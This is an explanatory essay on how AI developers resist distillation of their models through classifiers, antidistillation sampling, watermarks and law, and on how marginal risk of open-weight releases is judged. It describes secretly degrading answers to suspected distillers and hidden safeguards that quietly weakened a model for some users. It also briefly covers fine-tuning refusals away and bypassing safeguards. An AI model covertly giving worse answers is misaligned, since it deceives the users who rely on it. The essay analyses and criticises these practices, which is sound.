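A developer can also try to keep distillers from becoming customers, but this is hard when they buy through an intermediary, because the developer often sees only the intermediary's account. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies reaching American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of "transfer stations". The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share.

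Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, but they wouldn't show what a verified user will do with the model's answers. They would also slow down sign-up for everyone, force people to hand over documents, and shut out some who don't have the right ones.

Developers therefore also watch how accounts behave. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business would generate. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across several of them may look ordinary to each one. Such comparisons would probably work better than anything a single company can do, but they would involve sharing information about many customers who have done nothing wrong.

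Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on its main models to catch attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. By the company's measure, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This still matters because Claude has so many users: out of 10 million legitimate requests, the classifier could block almost 10,000. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard this accurate blocks, so an honest customer may occasionally pay for a request that was wrongly blocked. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits.

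### The 90 to 99% reduction

On 12 October, Anthropic announced early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure counts only reasoning tokens. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began extracting reasoning.

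Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own traffic. It can count only the distillation it recognises, so an unnoticed campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was. The count of reasoning tokens also leaves out Claude's ordinary answers and code, text that companies saved before October, and text they now collect from other developers' models instead. It measures how much text distillers got, not how much worse their student models became.

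The remaining 1 to 10% could still be useful. By Anthropic's earlier count, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude from May to July. If the same reduction applied to exchanges, Moonshot would get 2,500 to 25,000 a day. Collecting 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, would then take between 32 and 320 days instead of about three. That is a serious delay when new models appear every few months, but a project that needed only 1,000 good traces, as s1 did, would barely be delayed.

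The defences also cost Anthropic what it called meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. According to 许, the company admitted that businesses in the industry often have an incentive not to build defences, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Anthropic urged other developers and hosting companies to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker ones.

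### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can try to make its model's text bad to learn from instead of withholding it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, which changes how the developer's model, the teacher, chooses each token. The teacher still usually reaches the right answer, but a student model trained on its text gets worse.

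The developer doesn't know which student will train on the text, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method has four steps:

1. The developer measures the proxy's loss `ℓ` on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics problems. It computes the gradient `g`, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights would increase that loss fastest.
2. It makes a copy of the proxy and moves the copy's weights slightly in that direction. The copy is now a little worse at mathematics.
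3. Before the teacher writes a token, both versions of the proxy give a probability to every possible next token. The program compares them to give each token a score:

`Δ = [log p(token | text; θ_P + εg) − log p(token | text; θ_P)] / ε`

4. The teacher then picks a token with a probability proportional to:

`exp( log p(token | text; θ_T) / τ + λΔ )`

Here `θ_P` and `θ_T` are the weights of the proxy and the teacher. `ε` is the small distance the developer moved the copy's weights, `τ` is the temperature, and `λ` sets how strongly the scores influence the choice.

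A token's score is positive if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Savani and colleagues show that, for small steps, the score is proportional to how much training on that token would raise the proxy's loss. The teacher is therefore more likely to produce tokens that harm a student trained on them.

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and their scores are −1 and +1. With `λ` at 0.5 and `τ` at 1, the probabilities change to about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks the second word, which was already a reasonable choice. A word that started at one in 10,000 would remain very unlikely even with a score of +1, so the text stays sensible when `λ` is small.

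The teacher was a 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3B Qwen model, and the student was a 3B Llama model. In one comparison, the teacher still got 70% of the problems right, but training on its traces lowered the student's score below what it was before any distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's output more random, had the same effect on the student but reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, so a developer may not need to guess the student's design.

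A customer would notice the difference, though. In one published example, from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, it was asked about a painter's sales. The teacher began its reasoning by repeating the word "fiber", then wrote that it was designed to provide a kind of web request, and then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language while answering an English question. Even when the final answer is correct, garbled steps are little use to someone who wants to check the work. The method also requires the developer to run two extra small models for every token, which makes each answer cost more.

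Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial model. They also found that at mild settings the harm to the student model can fade after reinforcement learning. Newer methods are designed to reduce the side effects. *The Distillation Game*, for example, proposes one that takes less compute and preserves the traces better. These experiments use small models and mostly mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence about how well such a defence would protect a model like Claude.

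### Should developers alter answers in secret?

In their advisory, the agencies similarly urge American developers to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, explains that developers would do this without telling the user, and only when highly confident that a request was malicious.

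There is a sensible argument for keeping countermeasures secret. When a developer refuses a request or closes an account, the distiller knows at once and can try again from another. If the developer instead returns slightly worse answers, the distiller may not find out until it has paid for the data and trained on it. It is unclear how often this would work, since the agencies also report that the companies collecting answers already check them for signs of such countermeasures.

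The main objection to giving suspected distillers altered answers is that developers will sometimes suspect the wrong people. A blocked customer can complain, but one who gets subtly wrong code may put it into a product without noticing. Researchers who test models also wouldn't know whether they had measured the real model or a weakened one. And some altered answers would reach people who had nothing to do with distillation, such as the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude.

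Anthropic had already tried secret changes for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that secretly made the model less effective at helping users develop competing models. Its measures against distillation itself were visible to users. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even so, they drew so much criticism that Anthropic changed course within two days, and a spokesperson told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

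Secretly altering a model's outputs is easiest to justify when the developer has already confirmed that the account receiving them is fraudulent. The agencies' wording also covers suspected distillers, and in those cases the harm to honest users' trust could easily outweigh the harm to distillers.

### Marking the text

A watermark may let a developer prove that someone trained on its model's text, though it doesn't prevent the training. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Claude models released since 2 August 2026 watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic introduced the watermark to meet European rules on labelling AI-written text, so detecting such training would be a side benefit. The watermark is based on SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*).

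Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows how such a watermark works. Many sentences have places where several words would fit equally well, such as "solid" or "strong". A secret key and the preceding text determine which of these words count as matches, and the model is slightly more likely to choose a match. In Every's illustration, a marked paragraph has matches in 7 of 8 such places, and an ordinary one in 4 of 8. If each word has an even chance of matching, about 1 in 28 unmarked paragraphs would have 7 or more matches. Eight places are too few to prove that a paragraph is marked, but over thousands of words, anyone with the key can clearly detect the excess matches.

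A student trained on marked text can pick up the same slight preferences. *TextSeal* (2026) tested this on a small Qwen student with three kinds of watermark, including SynthID's, and clearly detected all three. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a proxy student to choose marks that a real student is more likely to inherit. If the student's weights are public, the closed model's developer can check the student's probabilities directly.

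Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's writing. The main downside for users is that the mark stays in text they copy elsewhere and can survive some editing. The drawback for preventing open copies is that a developer can test a rival's student model only after the rival publishes the weights or sells access to it, and nobody can recall published weights.

According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. He may have meant Google's watermark, which has been in Gemini's text since 2024, or he may have been using the word loosely. Anthropic didn't introduce its watermark until August, so he can't have meant that one.

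### Terms of use and copyright

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. Publishers of open-weight models have done so too. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) quotes a licence for Meta's Llama that forbids using the model's outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family.

These terms are contracts, so they bind only the people who accept them. A company that opens accounts with Anthropic accepts its terms, and Anthropic can close the accounts or sue if the company breaks them. Someone who downloads a file of Claude's answers from a public website usually has no agreement with Anthropic. Suing a company in China is also slow, and an American court's judgment may be hard to enforce there.

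Copyright would be more useful to developers than terms of use because it applies even to people who never agreed to the terms. But American copyright protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in an output to the customer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that model developers are unlikely to own any copyright in what their models write.

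This weakens the contracts as well. US contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to controlling who may copy a text. *The Mirage* compares model developers to Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it doesn't own. Genius banned copying in its terms of use and sued Google for allegedly showing its transcriptions in search results. The federal courts dismissed the case on these grounds. Other courts have enforced contracts that ban copying uncopyrighted material, so a developer might still win but couldn't count on it.

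### Trade secrets and computer fraud

A trade-secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and a defendant who obtained it by improper means. Claude's ordinary answers don't qualify, since Anthropic sells them to almost anyone. Its hidden reasoning is a better candidate because Anthropic encrypts it. American law counts misrepresentation as improper means but explicitly allows reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made. A court would have to decide whether collecting a model's reasoning through fake accounts is closer to misrepresentation or to reverse engineering.

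The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. A paying customer who trains on Claude's answers therefore probably breaks a contract but not this law. The case would be stronger against a company that kept using Claude under false names after Anthropic banned it. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

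Either claim would be about how someone got the text, and wouldn't make it illegal to train on a model's outputs in general.

### What the US government has done

The Trump administration has threatened more action than it has taken. In July 2026, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and the next day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. The agencies' September advisory contains recommendations rather than rules.

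There was also talk of putting the accused companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to export certain goods to. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government hadn't listed any of them over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Listing them may not achieve much. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, and by Anthropic's account Zhipu was still collecting Claude's answers a year and a half later.

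Zhou also reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences could make immediate government action less necessary. His remarks show that Anthropic's success could weaken the case for new laws, though they aren't official policy.

Congress has concentrated on who may use the resulting models:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models. It would also cover software built on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
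- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It extends to "derivative models", which include models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression.

Neither had become law by mid-October, and Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. The FIREWALL Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees also recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work.

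These limits apply to government purchasing, so private companies could keep using the models. The limits wouldn't prevent anyone from harvesting Claude's answers either. The derivative clause could affect American developers more than Chinese ones. An American start-up that trained its own model on R1's reasoning traces, as R1's licence allows, might be unable to sell it to the Pentagon.

### Who would broad rules hurt?

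Many American researchers rely on text generated by other people's models. Interconnects describes how the team behind Olmo 3, a fully open American model, generated synthetic training data using millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and cloud credits from a federal research programme. American academics and open-model developers used to worry that closed developers' terms would apply to them too. That worry faded in 2024, and no developer has taken action against a smaller one. A law against training on outputs could revive it, and American universities would be much easier to sue than Chinese laboratories.

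Fedasiuk argues that the United States should punish Chinese laboratories for large-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself. He considers a ban unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even if a ban worked, he thinks it would protect two or three leading companies and harm every other AI developer.

A rule against fake accounts and ban evasion would answer most of the objection, because it wouldn't affect a student who pays for 1,000 answers under her own name. Some uncertainty would remain, because she may still be breaking the developer's terms and would have to trust the developer not to sue. Developers could fix that themselves by allowing non-commercial research in their terms.

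Critics also accuse the closed developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. If a company may train on a novelist's book without permission, it is hard to see why copyright should stop another company from training on Claude's answers, which probably aren't copyrighted.

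The developers can reply that they object to deception. Reading a public web page doesn't require thousands of false identities, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method. That reply is less convincing from Anthropic because of the pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is a reason to doubt the companies' claims about fairness, but it doesn't reduce the safety risk. If an open model copied an ability that would help people attack hospitals, it would be just as dangerous however the original developer had obtained its training data.

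### What prevention can achieve

Good defences could make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones. A company that gets a tenth as much reasoning, pays for blocked requests and keeps losing accounts will take longer to copy a new ability. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. That fits the evidence that most of these models' abilities come from the companies' own training.

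A closed developer could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products. That would make harvesting its outputs harder, but other businesses could no longer build on the model. According to Interconnects, no leading laboratory is likely to give up its API soon, and distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while access is so widely distributed.

Training text also comes from sources other than a closed model's API. People post their conversations with closed models online, as they did on ShareGPT in 2023, and hobbyists publish sets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face. The developer's classifier can't stop a customer from publishing an answer. Open-weight models such as R1, QwQ and Kimi can serve as teachers too. Defences on closed models are therefore most useful for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Once an open-weight model has an ability, its outputs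 can be used to train others, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't prevent that by changing anything on their own servers.

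## How is the marginal risk of an open release measured?

A company deciding whether to publish an open-weight model that can help with hacking can test what the model can do. To estimate marginal risk, it also has to know what attackers could already do without the model, and the answer depends on which existing tools it counts. Researchers set out a method for such comparisons in 2024, and OpenAI published the most thorough example in 2025. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable, but their developers have mostly published less detail.

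### Six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method for measuring marginal risk, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. The example here is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or paying false invoices.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, a small gang downloads an open-weight model, has it read the public profiles of a company's 5,000 employees, and sends each of them a tailored email in a manager's name.
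2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Gangs already send phishing emails in bulk. They can also write tailored ones by hand or with a closed model, which will usually help with a polite reminder about an invoice.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters stop many of these messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and a second login step can make a stolen password useless.
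4. Look for evidence of added risk. Researchers could compare how many people the gang fools, and at what cost, with the open model, with a closed model and with neither. The open model probably adds little to a single email. It may add more to 5,000, because a closed model's developer might notice the bulk requests and close the account.
5. Work out how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Email providers could use models to detect tailored phishing, and companies could give staff physical security keys, which don't work on fake sites.
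6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. This analysis assumes that filters will keep up with better-written emails, and that a gang banned from one API can't simply open another account.

The last assumption matters a lot because if the gang can easily replace a banned account, the open model gives it little that it didn't already have.

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to score seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The phishing study, for example, didn't cover existing defences or show that open models added to the risk. None of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though that doesn't make them wrong. The researchers think these gaps partly explain why the debate had been so heated, since people were answering different parts of the question with different assumptions.

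They also analysed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it easy for people without technical skill to target a particular person, and there was already clear evidence of harm.

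The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Kimi K3 has since broken into a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, so the analysis would need repeating for current models.

The method also can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, which can be large. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

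### The US government's three conditions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied the idea to policy in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with similar models whose weights stay closed.
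- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

A risk has to meet all three, so a new model that is no more dangerous than one already available for download has no marginal risk by this definition. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

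NTIA also found that the available evidence could rarely show whether a risk met the conditions. Researchers mostly study released models, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after the developer has published them. NTIA recommended that the government keep evaluating models and prepare to respond, but not restrict open weights at that time.

This problem persists. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without reporting any results on hacking benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its assessment on 8 July and concluded that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in hacking. By then, the weights had been available to download for three weeks.

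### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can avoid that delay by testing its own model before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model to find out whether it would give attackers more help in biology and hacking than existing models did, and how much more dangerous someone could make it after release.

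Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because an attacker can train the refusals away. They trained gpt-oss this way themselves, bringing refusals close to zero without making the model less capable, and then trained it further in each of the two fields. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

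They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so a model weaker than o3 should be below that level too. The comparison with the open-weight models, some of which may themselves have learned from closed models, measured marginal risk.

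In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. Compared with the open-weight models, it scored about the same on two tests, slightly higher on one, and clearly higher on the fourth, which involves working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. It still did worse than human experts at this. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and around three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

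In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the modified model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

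"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but wouldn't advance it significantly, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The paper cautioned that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk, since many small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

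The conclusion was reasonable for biology. The researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. For hacking, the marginal risk is less certain because they compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with any open-weight model. They also had little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might make the model more capable than they did.

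OpenAI's study carries out the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps in detail. It uses test scores as its only measure of marginal risk and barely covers how well society could defend itself. This gap mattered less for a model that couldn't complete a simulated attack than it would for today's models.

Models have since far surpassed that level. In April 2026, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Open-weight models have also improved quickly. Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, whereas open-weight models from early and mid-2025 had been six to ten months behind. OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss is therefore not evidence that a model released now is safe.

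### What developers published in 2026

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the closest counterpart to OpenAI's study, explains how the company assessed its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

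Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because it can also work with images and sound. OpenAI's study had not considered this. But Thinking Machines' account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparisons were. Its argument also works only for a model that isn't the best available, and the company acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

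GLM-5.3 was a harder case for Zhipu in August 2026, because it had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both on a test of writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published these scores and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with chosen security partners. This was more than it had done for GLM-5.2. The scores compare the model's abilities with those of closed models, but they don't show how much attackers would gain from having it without a closed model's safeguards.

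On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary that sets rules for comparing its models with others. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek would compare each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. It would make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control, because a model that is ordinary overall may still be the most dangerous in one area.

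| Tier | The model's level in a given area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | routine safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | analysis against set danger levels, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin below those danger levels |

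According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek would also record how much each release adds to a risk, both by itself and together with earlier releases. Under these rules, a model with GLM-5.3's CyberGym score might well be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

The policy has some weak points. DeepSeek would rely on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. It would test models without the filters it uses on its own servers, but the published accounts don't mention training the models to stop refusing, which OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. It's unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

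Other developers don't have to follow any of these examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of how several governments and developers handle open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release one.

### When a rival has already released something similar

Developers of closed models also use marginal risk to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. Bengio and colleagues note that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, and several of the frameworks let a company relax its rules in response to what its competitors do.

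OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to the overall risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said only that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

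The argument for such clauses is that, without them, a careful company would lose customers to a careless one and no one would be safer. The objection is that one careless release could then weaken safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions partly address this objection, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

The reasoning is more convincing when applied to protecting a model's weights from theft. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for companies that must comply with European rules. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) doesn't require the strictest protection for a model that is inferior to an open-weight model already on the market, since a thief would gain little by stealing it when a better one is free.

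### How the baseline can reverse the verdict

Suppose testers ask beginners to carry out hacking tasks with different tools. The beginners complete 60% of the tasks with a new open-weight model whose refusals the testers have removed. The scores in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Tasks completed with it | Difference with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 15% | +45 points |
| Closed model with safeguards | 25% | +35 points |
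| Best existing open-weight model, refusals removed | 58% | +2 points |
| Closed model, safeguards switched off | 75% | −15 points |

Without misreporting any scores, a critic can use the first two rows to argue that the release would be dangerous, and the model's publisher can use the last two to argue that it would change almost nothing. NTIA's definition favours the publisher, because to count as marginal, a risk has to exceed every baseline that people can use, including the open-weight model that scored 58%.

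Under DeepSeek's policy, the new model would be in L2 if DeepSeek measured closed models with their safeguards off, since 60% is between 58% and 75%. If it measured them as ordinary customers use them, the same model would be in L3.

For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long written questions about creating biological threats. Human experts score about 20%, and OpenAI's publicly available closed models score about 0% because they always refuse. The modified gpt-oss scored higher than the experts, about the same as other open-weight models, and lower than a version of o3 without refusals. It therefore added a lot of dangerous ability relative to the public closed models but almost none relative to the other open-weight models.

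OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who gets past all the safeguards. That assumption fits a very skilled attacker but leaves out the protection safeguards provide against everyone else. In 2024, NTIA wrote that little was known about how well different safeguards worked, and that those on closed models might provide significant extra protection. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with GLM-5.3 suggests that they often do, at least against simple techniques. But Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, so a skilled attacker can sometimes do much better than a beginner.

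In the invented example, a beginner using a closed model would complete about 25% of the tasks, while an expert at bypassing safeguards might come close to the 75% possible without them. Compared with closed models, an open release therefore adds most for people who can't bypass the safeguards themselves but can download a model whose refusals someone else has removed. A developer that compares its model only with other open-weight models, as Thinking Machines mainly did, leaves out this difference. Publishing the comparison with each baseline and saying which attackers it applies to would be more informative.

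## What does the chain change in judging marginal risk?

If open-weight models soon match every closed one, publishing another open-weight model adds little harm, because people would have had something similar a few months later anyway. But many such releases can together add a lot of harm. If selling access to a closed model leads to an open copy, the developer arguably ought to count some of the copy's harm when judging the closed model's risk.

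### "It will be open soon anyway"

Suppose a new model would cause 10 units of harm a month if its developer published the weights, and 2 if the developer only sold access. Another developer will publish a similar model in six months, whatever happens. (The numbers in this example, and in the ones that build on it, are invented.) After six months people have an open model either way, so publishing now makes a difference only until then:

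`added harm = (harm per month if open − harm per month if closed) × L`

`L` is the number of months until a similar open-weight model would arrive anyway. If `L` is 6, the added harm is (10 − 2) × 6, or 48 units. If `L` is 2, it is 16 units.

When closed models' answers help other developers catch up, `L` gets shorter. A working chain therefore lowers the marginal risk of each open release, but it doesn't make the release any safer, as the total harm over 24 months shows:

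| | Similar open model arrives in month 2 | Similar open model arrives in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the weights now | 240 | 240 |
| Developer only sells access | 224 | 192 |
| Added harm from publishing | 16 | 48 |

Publishing leads to 240 units of harm in both columns. It looks better in the first only because keeping the weights private leads to more harm there. Defences against distillation make publishing look worse by making the private option safer. Delaying the similar model from month 2 to month 6 would prevent 32 units of harm if the developer kept its weights private, but it would also triple the marginal risk of publishing. A low marginal risk can therefore be a sign that dangerous abilities are spreading quickly.

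Developers already make a version of this argument about similar models that exist today. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much less for those well below them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google similarly reasons that releasing one of its own models probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. "It will be open soon" bases the argument on a forecast of what people will be able to download, rather than on what they can download now.

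`L` can differ from the measured lag between closed and open models. That lag has recently been around three to six months on most general measures, and it is a reasonable guess at `L` for a developer considering publishing the weights of the best closed model. `L` may be much shorter for a developer whose model is only level with other open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a developer judging its release against "a moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open-weight models of similar capability.

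A forecast can also be wrong, and even a small chance of a long wait can greatly increase the expected harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a similar model arrives in two months and a 20% chance that none arrives for two years. The average wait is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 24, or 6.4 months, so the expected added harm is about 51 units, compared with the 16 units a developer would report if it used only the most likely date.

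The formula also assumes that the first model adds nothing once the similar model arrives. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, for deliberate misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that all three conditions usually hold. For example, an attacker may use a famous model because they don't realise that an obscure one can help. If a well-known developer's release kept adding even 1 unit a month after the similar model arrived in month 6, it would add another 18 units by month 24.

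Accidents fit the formula even less well, because more people get bad medical advice when more people use an unreliable model, whether or not another unreliable model exists.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a developer is concerned only when a release would raise attackers' abilities by at least 5 points on some test. Ten open releases follow one another, and each raises those abilities by 4 points. None of the ten assessments leads to any concern, but attackers' abilities have risen by 40 points.

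A working chain makes this more likely. If developers can copy each new ability within weeks, open-weight models appear more often and each is only slightly better than the one before.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a frog in slowly heating water, and argue that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of total risk before they measure small additions to it. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The post-AI baseline rises with every release, and Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

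The essay *marginal risk is bs*, posted on LessWrong, makes the same objection more bluntly. A developer whose next step would fail a marginal-risk test can pass by taking several smaller steps. Risk also rises faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, it goes up by about 10%.

A commenter replied that the risks from different developers overlap. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The total risk is about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers, so the third adds only about 3 percentage points. The essay's author accepted that simply adding up the developers' risks overstates the total when the risks are this large.

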